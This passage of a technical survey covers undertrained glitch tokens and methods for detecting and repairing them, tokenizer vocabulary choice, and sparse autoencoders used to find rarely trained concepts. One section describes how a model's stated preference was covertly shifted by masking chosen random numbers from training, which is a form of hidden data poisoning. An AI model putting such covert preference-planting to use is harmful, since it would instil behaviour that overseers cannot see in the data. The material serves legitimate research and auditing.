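The best definition depends on what the tester wants to know. Someone auditing a model's training coverage needs a list of tokens that were nearly all rare in training, because each entry should point to text that the training data lacked. Land and Bartolo's method, which combines the model's weights with a strict prompting test, suits this purpose. A tester without access to the weights could use several repetition prompts with examples and count only the tokens that fail all of them.

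A company that uses a model to process product names, database fields or program code needs the model to reproduce strings exactly, and miscopying a common token does as much harm as miscopying a rare one. A sensible first test is to have the model repeat each token and check for an exact match, then have it copy the token within a full sentence. Spelling and counting matter for some products, such as word games, but they need a separate score, because combining them with repetition makes a model that spells badly look like one with gaps in its vocabulary.

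These users have little reason to save time with a detector that misses a third of the failures. Zhang and colleagues' slowest full test, on Gemma 2B's 256,000 tokens, took about two and a half days on two processors, and a developer has to run a full test only once per model. Search methods are more useful for very large models or for a quick look at many models.

A broad list of tokens is useful for safety testing because a missed token could leave a weakness undiscovered, and testing a well-trained token by mistake takes only a few extra prompts. But if a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt containing a listed token, that is weak evidence that undertraining caused the harm, because the token may have appeared millions of times in the training data.

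## Controlled experiments that change the tokens or the training

A language model may fail on a string because it has learned little about one token, or because the string would be hard for it however it was tokenized. An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing only the tokens that encode the text, while keeping the text and the model the same. This is usually possible because several token sequences decode to the same bytes. Tang and colleagues did this for the glitch tokens of ten models, meaning every token that a model could not repeat, spell or count the characters of.

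### Deleting merges

The simplest change is to delete the merge rule that builds a glitch token. In the toy tokenizer, deleting the merge of "q" and "ix" would split "qix" into those two pieces. Tang and colleagues first tried this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.8 27B. They deleted the last merge of every glitch token at once, retokenized the whole vocabulary and repeated the tests. This repaired 36.82% of Llama's glitch tokens and 40.73% of Qwen's.

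The deletions also broke many normal tokens. "rastructure" is a glitch token in Qwen, but the tokenizer also builds "Infrastructure" from it, which the model normally handles well. Without the merge that produces "rastructure", "Infrastructure" reaches the model in three pieces and fails the tests. The toy tokenizer has the same weakness, because deleting the unused entry "th" would prevent it from building "the". In Llama, the deletions repaired about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300, so the share of the vocabulary that fails rose from 17.17% to 18.91%. In Qwen, it rose from 11.86% to 12.74%.

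Breaking the tokens into smaller pieces did not consistently repair more of them. When Tang and colleagues deleted one, two or three levels of merges, the share of glitch tokens repaired in Llama was 36.82%, 33.14% and 37.84%, respectively. In Qwen, the share was highest at two levels, at 44.23%. In both models, each additional level did more damage to normal tokens.

### Choosing a replacement for each token

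GlitchPatch runs after the unmodified tokenizer and replaces each known glitch token in the output with other tokens that decode to the same bytes. It does not change "infrastructure", because the glitch token "rastructure" does not appear in that word's final tokenization. GlitchPatch never replaces a normal token, so its reported regression rate of zero follows from its design, not from an experiment.

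Most of the work is in choosing the replacements, which happens in advance.

1. **List the possible paths.** The program treats the positions between a token's bytes as points on a line. It links two points if a normal token covers exactly the bytes between them. Every route from the first point to the last is a possible replacement, as long as it adds no more than eight tokens.
2. **Rank the paths cheaply.** Three short prompts estimate how often each piece fails alone, f(v), and how often two neighbouring pieces fail together, f(u, v). A path with pieces v₁, v₂, … gets the score J = Σ f(vⱼ) + 0.5 Σ f(vⱼ₋₁, vⱼ) + 0.02 Δ, where Δ is the number of tokens it adds. The eight paths with the lowest scores go forward.
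3. **Test those paths in full prompts.** A path must pass one test each of repeating, spelling and counting. Twelve further prompts determine its utility.
4. **Confirm the winner.** The path with the highest utility must pass four new prompts. If it fails any of them, the original token stays.

The utility of a path is

U = N_fix / 12 − 2 N_reg / m₊ − 0.02 Δ / 8

Here N_fix is the number of prompts that failed with the original token and now pass, N_reg is the number that passed and now fail, and m₊ is the number that passed originally. Suppose the original token passes 6 of the 12 prompts. A three-token path that fixes five prompts and breaks none scores 5/12 − 0 − 0.005, or about 0.41. A two-token path that fixes all six failures but breaks one prompt that had passed scores 0.5 − 0.33 − 0.0025, or about 0.16. The program would choose the first path. It rejects any path that scores 0.05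 or less.

This procedure repaired 85.10% of glitch tokens on average, from 80.50% in Gemma 4 E4B to 91.04% in Llama 3.1 70B. The final tests used prompts that the search had not used. In Qwen3.8, the program stored a replacement for 89.2% of the glitch tokens, and 87.5% passed the final tests, so only a few of the replacements had passed the search by luck.

Much of the success depends on which path is chosen. Tang and colleagues also applied fixed rules to the same tokens, such as always undoing the last merge, while leaving normal tokens unchanged. Rules based on the merge history repaired 35% to 45% of the tokens in three models. In Qwen3.8, choosing the path that ranked best on a score that takes little compute repaired 71.83%, and testing eight paths raised this to 87.50%. Testing 16 added less than half a percentage point.

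### What a successful swap shows

If a swap repairs a token, the fault was in what the model learned about that token as an input, not in the string, because the same model now handles the same string correctly. The swap does not change the token's unembedding, so the model may still be unable to output the token. It can pass these tests anyway by writing the string in shorter tokens, because the tests compare text rather than token IDs.

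A faulty input vector does not prove that the token was rare in training. A model may use a common word correctly but spell it poorly, and splitting the word makes its letters easier to work out. But poor spelling cannot be the main explanation for GlitchPatch's repairs, because copying a token does not require spelling it. GlitchPatch repaired an average of 82.24% of the tokens that failed the repetition test, nearly the same share as in the full set.

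Replacing glitch tokens also improved the models' predictions of the text that followed. Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra write passages of about 200 tokens, each containing one glitch token, and measured how well the models predicted the next 32 tokens, which were identical before and after the replacement. The prediction loss (the sum of the negative log-probabilities) fell by 3.8% on average, and by 4.4% where GlitchPatch had repaired the token. The replacements therefore gave the models better information about the content of the text.

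The study did not take the same measurement for normal tokens, so it is unknown how much of the gain would come from splitting any word. It also did not compare the repairs with how often each token occurred in training. The results show that the models learned some tokens badly, and rarity is one likely reason among several.

### The tokens that stay broken

In Qwen3.8, 12.5% of the glitch tokens remained unrepaired. For 5.00%, mostly single bytes and other short units, the vocabulary has no other way to tokenize the text. This also happens in the toy tokenizer, where "q" has nothing smaller to replace it and every way of writing "qix" needs the untrained "q". The swap test cannot be run on these tokens, so it cannot show why they fail.

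Another 5.6% had a possible replacement whose benefit was too small to accept, and 1.7% got a replacement that failed the final tests. The few remaining cases failed for technical reasons, such as having no successful prompts to compare with.

When Tang and colleagues lowered the acceptance threshold to zero, GlitchPatch found replacements for 94.8% of the tokens but repaired only 90.23%. The remaining 4.6% had replacements but still failed at least one test, even though every piece in those replacements passes all the tests alone. Either those strings are hard for the model in any form, or the pieces do not work well together.

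General ability seems to matter. Llama 3.1 8B had 3,304 unrepaired tokens, while Llama 3.1 70B had 1,423. The two models share a vocabulary, so a lack of possible splits cannot explain the difference, although the larger model has more normal tokens to use as pieces.

### Repairs inside the model

Other repairs keep the glitch token in the input and change how the network processes it. They help locate the fault, but their reported success rates vary widely depending on who measured them.

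GlitchProber, whose detector uses activity inside the network, also has a repair method. Zhang and colleagues first look for neurons that are active for more than 99% of normal tokens and neurons that are active for none of them. When a known glitch token appears, the program raises the activity of the first group by β and divides the activity of the second by α. It calculates β and α from the average differences between normal and glitch tokens. In Llama 2, the repair changes layers 19 to 28 of 32. Changing the layers closest to the output made it less effective, even though the activity of glitch tokens is also abnormal there.

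GlitchEdit, which Tang and colleagues introduced along with GlitchQuiz, changes only the glitch token's embedding. It blends the embedding with those of one to ten normal neighbours in different proportions, and keeps a blend if the model's behaviour improves. This is the most direct test of the learned vector, because the token and its position stay the same, as do all the other weights in models with separate input and output embedding tables. The neighbours' vectors do not contain the glitch token's spelling, so if a blend lets the model repeat the token, the original vector presumably held enough information to identify it, but in a form that the later layers handled badly.

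GlitchCleaner adds a small set of trained weights. Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + λAB

The switch λ is 1 if the input contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise. A and B are trained on glitch tokens paired with correct answers and add less than 0.1% to the model's size.

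Tang and colleagues compared all three with GlitchPatch on the same ten models, which have about 1.58 million normal tokens between them.

| Repair | What it changes | Mean share repaired | Range across models | Normal tokens broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activity of selected neurons | 24.63% | 12.4–36.2% | 382 |
| GlitchEdit | The token's embedding | 58.39% | 50.8–66.4% | 182 |
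| GlitchCleaner | Added weights in later layers | 70.73% | 59.1–81.3% | 713 |
| GlitchPatch | Tokens in the input | 85.10% | 80.5–91.0% | 0 |

The original studies report much higher figures for two of these methods, averaging 50.06% for GlitchProber and 86.88% for GlitchCleaner over the same five older models. Both averages cover only the repetition test, but that does not explain the gap, because Tang and colleagues' averages were slightly lower still, at 22.9% and 68.3%, when they counted only tokens that fail that test. The choice of models does not fully explain the gap either, because GlitchCleaner repaired 95.09% of Llama 3.1 8B's glitch tokens in its own study and 68.07% in the later one.

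A likelier reason is that Fan and colleagues trained and tested the added weights on the same tokens with the same prompt wording. The weights may have been fitted to that one prompt, whereas the later comparison used the GlitchQuiz prompts. The reported lead of more than 30 percentage points over GlitchProber is also uncertain, because Fan and colleagues took GlitchProber's repair rates from its original paper, which had identified a different set of glitch tokens.

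The wording of the prompt greatly affects how many tokens fail, even without a repair. Fan and colleagues tested the chat version of Llama 2 7B with nearly the same prompt as Zhang and colleagues, but added the opening words of the answer. They found 4,743 glitch tokens, while Zhang and colleagues had found 6,425. Fan and colleagues had excluded 229 special or unusable entries beforehand, so at least 1,453 tokens, more than a fifth of the original list, apparently stopped failing because of the prompt.

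The later comparison also has weaknesses. The team that ran it had designed both GlitchPatch and GlitchEdit. When GlitchCleaner's switch is at zero, its added weights do nothing, so a normal token can break only if the prompt also contains a glitch token. But Tang and colleagues attribute the 713 broken tokens to small effects of the added weights on other tokens, which suggests that the switch in their version did not fully reach zero. The comparison may therefore underrate GlitchCleaner.

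Fine-tuning a whole model on a narrow set of examples to repair its glitch tokens can damage abilities it already had. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 3,000 examples of repeating tokens. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 45.3% to 22.9%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. The share of programming problems it solved at the first attempt fell from 12.9% to 0.9%. With GlitchProber instead of fine-tuning, the model scored 41.7% on MMLU and solved 10.3% of the programming problems. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model and saw a much smaller drop on MMLU, from 46.4% to 42.3%, so such severe damage is avoidable.

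### Familiar tokens in unfamiliar arrangements

GlitchPatch works only because models can often read token sequences that the tokenizer never produces. Zheng and colleagues found that models can also often read ordinary text split into tokens at random, but the models Jang and colleagues tested often failed to repeat improbable pairs of incomplete tokens.

Part of the difference comes from what the tests require. A model can often answer a benchmark question from the general sense of the text, but to copy a string it must get every character right. When Tang and colleagues replaced each glitch token with single characters or bytes and removed the limit on length, the three models they tested passed all the tests for only 48% to 54% of the tokens. Yet post-trained models in Zheng and colleagues' study answered fluently when whole prompts were split into characters. Together, these results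 suggest that a model can understand text in this form without being able to copy, spell and count it reliably.

Whether the pieces contain whole characters also matters. A random split of an English word leaves whole letters, but Jang and colleagues' token pairs contain parts of characters. When they split the same text at character boundaries, Llama 3.1 could repeat nearly all of it, so the text itself was not the main difficulty for that model.

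Normal tokens can fail in combination, so GlitchPatch's ranking penalises neighbouring tokens that fail together. Removing this penalty lowered the repair rate from 87.50% to 81.73% in Qwen3.8, and by about five or six points in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B, because the search chose more paths whose tokens looked reliable individually but failed together.

However, familiarity does not reliably predict which combinations will work. When Tang and colleagues allowed only pieces from each token's own merge history, the repair rate in Qwen3.8 was 73.82%. Allowing any normal token raised it by almost 14 percentage points, so many of the best replacements were splits that byte-pair encoding would not produce while building the token.

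Robustness also differs between languages, according to *Language Models Are Not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization Across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026). This may be because letters in most non-Latin scripts take more than one byte, so an unusual split of Hindi or Thai text can create incomplete tokens like those Jang and colleagues tested.

Developers can train a model to handle different ways of splitting text into tokens. BPE-dropout, one of the techniques that Tang and colleagues mention, randomly skips some merges during training, so the same text appears as several different token sequences. This should also give some training to tokens such as "th", which the standard tokenization almost always merges into longer ones.

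### Tokenizers with fewer unused entries

Researchers have to train models that differ in only one respect to find out why a model learned some tokens badly, because swapping tokens in a finished model cannot show the cause. Chizhov and colleagues did this on a small scale by changing how the tokenizer chooses its vocabulary. They trained a series of 100-million-parameter models on the same program code, with the same settings and the same vocabulary size of 32,768.

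Ordinary byte-pair encoding merges the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens. Chizhov and colleagues also count the code repositories and programming languages in which each pair occurs. Their method, source-attributed BPE, multiplies the pair's frequency by one or both counts, or skips pairs that occur in too few places.

Suppose one pair occurs 5,000 times in a single project and another occurs 1,000 times across 200 projects. Ordinary BPE merges the first pair before the second. If pairs are instead scored by F × log R, where F is the number of occurrences and R is the number of projects, the first pair scores 5,000 × log 1 = 0 and the second scores 1,000 × log 200, or about 5,300 with natural logarithms. The second pair then takes priority, and the first pair's score of 0 gives no reason to merge it.

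The number of undertrained tokens fell sharply under every version. Chizhov and colleagues applied Land and Bartolo's procedure to the 646 most suspicious tokens in each model. They also counted how many of its entries each tokenizer used on code from repositories created after the training data was collected.

| Rule for choosing a pair | Confirmed undertrained, of 646 | Entries used on new code |
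|---|---|---|
| F (ordinary BPE) | 640 | 29,240 |
| F × log(R + 1) | 202 | 30,876 |
| F × L | 151 | 31,267 |
| F × log R | 72 | 31,066 |
| F, skipping pairs in fewer than 4 languages | 52 | 31,416 |
| F × log R × L | 44 | 31,567 |

Replacing log(R + 1) with log R mainly affects pairs that occur in a single repository, whose score drops from a low value to zero. This change alone reduced the number of confirmed tokens from 202 to 72, which shows that strings from single projects were a major cause.

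Models of the same size passed nearly all the tests with a different tokenizer, so small model size is not a good explanation for the failures. The true effect may be larger than the table shows. With ordinary BPE, 99% of the tested tokens failed, so there were probably more undertrained tokens among the untested ones.

The best version compressed text slightly better than ordinary BPE, averaging 3.642 bytes per token compared with 3.623. Most of the remaining undertrained tokens were fragments such as "OOLEAN" and "trieve", which the tokenizer needs to build "BOOLEAN" and "retrieve". Changing the order of merges cannot remove these fragments. Other methods delete them from the vocabulary, but require a different procedure for tokenizing text.

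It is uncertain how well this would work for general-purpose models. In StarCoder2, variable and function names, which the method targets, made up 44% of the most suspicious tokens. In Qwen2.5 Coder, 93% were non-Latin words or characters. For natural-language text, Chizhov and colleagues suggest counting documents or books instead of repositories, and they advise against counting languages. Counting languages would lower the priority of a word from a small language because it occurs in only one, however useful it is to its speakers.

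The experiment shows that choosing entries better leaves fewer of them untrained. It does not show that the resulting model behaves better on ordinary tasks, because the models were too small for serious tests of programming ability.

### Leaving random numbers out of the loss

A gap in training can also affect behaviour that has no visible connection to the missing material. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed the animal a model named as its favourite by choosing which random numbers it did not learn to predict.

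The experiment grew out of research on subliminal learning, in which a "teacher" model with some preference, such as a fondness for owls, writes lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on the lists acquires the preference. Anthropic reports that the preference does not transfer if the two models have different base models, such as GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5, which suggests that the lists contain patterns specific to one model. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* proposes that certain numbers are entangled with certain animals inside a model. The lab induced the preference for owls without training by telling a model to "love the number 087".

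Long and Paulo removed the teacher. They took 19,990 prompts that ask a model to continue a list of numbers and filled the replies with random numbers between 0 and 999. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on all of these examples, then estimated how learning each number affected the model's answer about its favourite animal.

The estimate compares two gradients. Let gₖ be the gradient of the loss on number k. Let q be the gradient of the loss on the answer "elephant", scaled to unit length, minus the average of the same quantity for 16 other animals. A training step on number k moves the weights by −ηgₖ, where η is the learning rate, so it changes the loss on "elephant", relative to the other animals, by about

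−η (q · gₖ)

If q · gₖ is positive, learning the number makes "elephant" more likely. If it is negative, learning the number makes "elephant" less likely.

Suppose q is (1, 0) and three numbers have the gradients (0.3, 0.4), (−0.5, 0.1) and (0.2, −0.5). Their dot products with q are 0.3, −0.5 and 0.2, which add to zero, so training on all three has no overall effect on the answer. Without the second number, the sum is 0.5, and training on the other two pushes the model towards "elephant".

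Long and Paulo then trained the original model again on the same lists, but masked some of the numbers from the loss. The model still read those numbers but was not trained to predict them. Each result is an average over five training runs, with 200 questions per run.

Before training, the model named the elephant in 17% of its answers. Training with the most anti-elephant 27% of the numbers masked raised this rate to 80%, while masking the most pro-elephant numbers reduced it to about zero. When Long and Paulo masked the numbers that worked against cats and wolves, cats rose from 2% to 54% and wolves from 4% to 45%. Animals that the model rarely chose were harder to promote. Snakes, dragons and orangutans reached only 6% to 8%, and the rate for polar bears barely changed.

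Long and Paulo sorted the numbers into ten equal groups, from the most pro-elephant to the most anti-elephant, and masked one group at a time. The elephant rate rose steadily from 1% to 50% across the groups, so the effect did not depend on a few special numbers. One or two entangled numbers are therefore unlikely to explain it, though many weak links of the same kind could.

The links seem to be accidents of each model's training. The numbers that worked best differed between models, even those trained with the same recipe but a different random seed or data order. The best numbers also depended on the state of the model. When Long and Paulo calculated the scores from the released model, before any training on numbers, masking raised the elephant rate only to 25–28%. They call the work preliminary and are unsure why the method works.

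This gap differs from an undertrained token. The model's answer to an ordinary question changed because of what training left out elsewhere, not because the model misread an unfamiliar input. Nobody could have predicted the change by reading the lists, which contained only random numbers.

But the omissions had to be chosen carefully. When Long and Paulo masked numbers at random, the elephant rate stayed between 18% and 21%, no matter what share they masked. Accidental gaps would probably cancel out too, unless the missing examples all pushed the model in a similar direction. A developer's filter could create such a gap because it removes related material rather than a random sample, but Long and Paulo did not test one in this experiment.

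## Rare features inside the network

Researchers have no list of every kind of prompt, but they could examine the concepts that a model represents internally. Sparse autoencoders produce lists of these concepts and show how often each one is active, which might reveal concepts that training barely covered.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

At each token, every layer of a language model produces a vector, often of a few thousand numbers, called the layer's activity. Models seem to represent many more concepts than the vector has numbers by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network meant to recover these directions. It converts the activity into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all zero, then rebuilds the activity from that list.

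Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. An autoencoder of this kind rebuilds the activity x as

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, b is a constant vector and fᵢ(x) is the feature's strength. The encoder calculates the strength as

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

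with learned weights wᵢ and a learned constant cᵢ. Training minimises the average over many tokens of

|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) |dᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature, which keeps most strengths at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers call the full set of features a dictionary.

A feature's firing frequency is the share of tokens on which its strength is above zero. Training favours frequent features because the loss is averaged over tokens. Suppose a dictionary has no feature for either of two concepts, and each concept adds 4 to the squared error whenever it occurs. If one occurs on one token in 1,000 and the other on one in a million, they add 0.004 and 0.000004 to the average error. A dictionary with room for only one will almost certainly represent the more common one.

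### Rare features and dead features

*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that the firing frequencies of features roughly follow a power law with an exponent between −1.0 and −1.2, so the 1,000th most frequent feature fires about a tenth as often as the 100th, or slightly less. The rarest features fired much less often than this pattern predicts. Part of that gap may come from the sample of 100,000 tokens, which is too small to measure how often a feature fires if it fires less than once per 100,000 tokens.

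Rare features can still be meaningful. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found no correlation between how often a feature fires and how easy it is to interpret. In the paper's autoencoder for a chest X-ray model, one feature fired on only 159 of 500,000 samples, but describing it as a raised half of the diaphragm predicted its activity with an F1 score of 0.97.

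A dead feature is one that never fires, but researchers can only check a limited amount of text. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. A feature that fires at random once in 12 million tokens on average has a 43% chance (e^(−10/12)) of being counted as dead by this test. In autoencoders trained on artificial data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found features that were counted as dead but did fire occasionally, at intervals much longer than the counting window.

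### How common a concept must be

Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders of three sizes and checked which concepts had their own feature. They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt that named it and took the five most active features on the last token. Claude described what made each feature fire, and a person judged whether any description was specific to that concept. They compared the results with how often each name occurred in text similar to the autoencoders' training data.

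Common concepts nearly always had a feature, and rare ones usually did not. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly lower than one divided by the number of live features.

| Dictionary size | Dead features | Features in use | Even chance for a concept that occurs slightly less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | once in 1.0 million tokens |
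| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features. If the autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples to learn each feature, the training text would have to grow in proportion.

A model can have a concept even if the dictionary has no feature for it. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The dictionary can also represent a concept by combining features, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" for New York City.

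The threshold also doesn't show how often a concept must occur for the model itself to learn it. Templeton and colleagues point out that the autoencoders' training text closely resembled Sonnet's, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two texts. In the table, the threshold differs by a factor of about 12 between dictionaries for the same model, so it must depend heavily on the autoencoder.

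### Why features die

Later work suggests that dead features are usually a fault of the autoencoder. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, applied autoencoders with identical settings to models of language, images, proteins and DNA. Almost no features died for GPT-2, but 72% died for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

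They found that most of the dead features were dead before training began. Let μ be the average activity over all inputs. Before the cut-off at zero, and with the constants still at zero, a feature's strength is

wᵢ · x = wᵢ · μ + wᵢ · (x − μ)

Part of a feature's pre-activation is the same for every input, and the rest depends on the input. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A feature whose random starting weight on that coordinate is −0.01 starts at −10, which no input can overcome, so it never fires. It therefore gets no gradient, and its own weights cannot change. A feature with a weight of +0.01 starts at +10 and fires on every input.

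Simon and colleagues measure the problem as γ = |μ| / |σ|, where σ holds the standard deviation of each coordinate. The expected share of features that start out dead in this way is

Φ(−C / γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 inputs. With γ = 1 the share is 0.001%, and with γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, it is 39%. Many autoencoders also keep only the k strongest features for each input, and this competition kills more. Subtracting μ from the activity beforehand reduced the share of features that were dead at the start from 98% to under 5% for AlphaFold3.

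For every language model they tested, Simon and colleagues trained an autoencoder with no dead features. For Gemma 2 2B, *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that 54% to 69% of features died with a standard encoder, but at most 0.1% died with one that compares only the directions of vectors. Another common remedy is an extra loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the others missed. With such a term, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) recorded at most 3 dead features out of 16,384.

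If changing the encoder can revive more than half of the features in a 16,384-feature dictionary without any change to the language model, those dead features were not evidence that any part of the model was undertrained. In Anthropic's largest dictionary, 65% of the features were dead. The causes may be similar, although that dictionary was about 2,000 times as large and nobody outside the company can retrain it.

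### Activity that autoencoders leave unexplained

Sparse autoencoders do not reconstruct a model's activity perfectly, and researchers call the part they miss dark matter. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked how much of it consists of features the autoencoder has not yet learned.

Researchers tested whether a linear rule could predict the dictionary's reconstruction error from the original activity. If the activity is (3, 2) and the dictionary has a feature only for the first coordinate, it reconstructs (3, 0) and leaves an error of (0, 2). The rule "take the second coordinate" predicts the error exactly for this and any other input. Missing directions should therefore leave a linearly predictable error. A linear rule will not recover an error that comes from something more complicated.

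Engels and colleagues applied the test to hundreds of published autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear rule predicted between 15% and 72% of the error, and about half on average. In the middle layers, larger dictionaries had a smaller linear error, but the nonlinear error stayed about the same when the number of active features was held fixed. This suggests that some of the dark matter will remain however large the dictionary is. Autoencoders of different sizes also tended to fail on the same tokens, so researchers can use a small dictionary's errors to predict where a large one will do badly.

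As a check, Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders separately on the linear and nonlinear error. The one trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on nonlinear error, and its features scored about 5 percentage points higher on interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction but modest, so the linear error probably doesn't consist only of missing concepts.

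Unexplained activity is therefore an unreliable sign of an undertrained region. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens had only about a 22% chance of appearing in the test sample, which contained about 247,000 tokens of ordinary text. Many such concepts together could account for some of the error, but much of it must come from material that the model processes all the time.

### Whether larger dictionaries reach rare concepts

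Nobody has a complete list of a real model's concepts, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activity from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. The most common directions were active in about one sample in 16, and the rarest in one in 316,000. The researchers then trained four leading types of autoencoder, each with 3,200 features to match the number of directions.

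All four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the directions they recovered were among the most common. In this set-up, the rarer half of the directions supplies only about 0.7% of all activity, so an autoencoder can miss all of them and still score well. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them, but the other three types still recovered almost none, so rarity was not the only obstacle.

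The training method has some effect on how well sparse autoencoders recover rare features. On another artificial dataset, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) found that measures to prevent inactive features also helped standard autoencoders recover rare ones, and that a new training method did better still at every feature frequency.

Making a dictionary larger adds features, but many of them divide up concepts the smaller one already covered. Anthropic's smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. The larger dictionaries also had features for some new concepts, such as earthquakes. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives another example of splitting, in which a feature for punctuation can split into separate features for commas, full stops and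 question marks. A feature that fires rarely may therefore be a small piece of a common concept rather than a rare concept.

Splitting could in theory absorb most of the added capacity. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, which a dictionary can always describe slightly better with more features. Suppose the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the error left by n features on one concept falls as n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the error on common concepts falls so slowly that most new features go to them and few reach rare concepts. Nobody knows the values of α and β for real models. In some of the study's toy experiments, adding features to one concept soon stopped helping, which would leave more features for rare concepts.

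### Dictionaries trained on specialised text

An autoencoder cannot learn a feature for something that its own training data barely contains. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), an autoencoder trained on photographs of birds had no feature for purple underparts because very few of the photographs showed them. The image models it analysed had learned from other, much larger collections, which may not have had the same gap.

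Undertrained regions are hard to find with an autoencoder because researchers usually train it on text like the model's own training text. A concept that was too rare for the model to learn properly will also be too rare for the autoencoder to learn. One solution is to train the autoencoder on much more text about a chosen subject.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, used about 9,200 tokens of physics text to search a large web collection for passages with similar meaning. They then continued training a general autoencoder for Gemma 2B on the 13.9 million tokens they found. The resulting autoencoder covered many more of the rare words in physics papers than one trained further on the whole collection.

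They also tried a loss that gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples:

L̃ = (1/t) log[(1/N) Σᵢ exp(t Lᵢ)]

Lᵢ is the ordinary loss on example i, N is the number of examples, and t sets how much the formula emphasizes high losses. If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the plain average is 2, but the formula with t = 2 gives about 4.3. Training can then lower this combined loss mainly by improving the worst example, which is more likely to contain a rare concept.

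Muhamed and colleagues used specialised dictionaries to correct a biased classifier. It had been trained to tell professors from nurses on examples of only male professors and female nurses, so it relied partly on gender. Removing the features responsible raised accuracy by 12.5% on the group it classified least accurately. The result shows that features from a specialised dictionary can be used to change behaviour usefully, although gender is not a rare concept.

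In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models on medical questions alone. These explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders trained on general text, and left less error that could be predicted linearly. They had features for infectious mononucleosis and for the hair cells of the inner ear, while the example features listed for Gemma Scope include ones for the words "often", "a" and "an". The comparison favours the medical autoencoders because it uses the kind of text they were trained on, and about 94% of their training examples came from a single collection of entrance exam questions. It still shows how much the features an autoencoder learns depend on its training text.

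O'Neill and colleagues also cite an earlier finding, more important for safety, that autoencoders trained on pre-training text lacked features for refusing a request, while those trained on chats had them. An autoencoder trained on pre-training text could therefore miss behaviour that post-training adds.

Specialised dictionaries work only if someone has already chosen a subject. They could help a developer who suspects that a model had little training on a subject such as industrial control systems, but they cannot reveal a gap nobody suspects.

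### Searching for a thinly trained concept

Together, these techniques could be used to find concepts that training barely covered and to test how a model behaves when those concepts are active.

1. **Rank the features by firing frequency.** Run the model on a large sample of text and count how often each feature fires. For a feature that fires once in 10 million tokens, a sample of 100 million gives only about ten examples. To find concepts that are familiar from pre-training but rare in post-training, count each feature on both kinds of text and look for those with a large difference.
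2. **Read the texts that activate each rare feature.** These should include weak activations as well as strong ones. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to names such as "the Golden Gate Bridge feature", because most of the text that activates this feature has nothing to do with the bridge.
3. **Amplify the feature.** Add a multiple of its direction to the activity, x′ = x + s dᵢ, and see how the model's answers change as s grows. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) uses this method to study why models repeat themselves.
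4. **Compare behaviour on natural prompts.** Write prompts that activate the feature without any interference, and similar prompts that do not, and compare the answers.

No published study appears to have followed these steps and found unwanted behaviour. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, power-seeking and dangerous knowledge, and amplifying such features changed Sonnet's output. But they looked for those features using prompts about those subjects, not by ranking features by rarity. They also warn that a model can represent lying without being inclined to lie.

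*BehaviorBox* (2025) is a partial precedent for the fourth step. It uses an autoencoder to find narrow kinds of text on which two language models perform differently. It measures how well the models predict text, so it could reveal a weakness but not a harmful aim.

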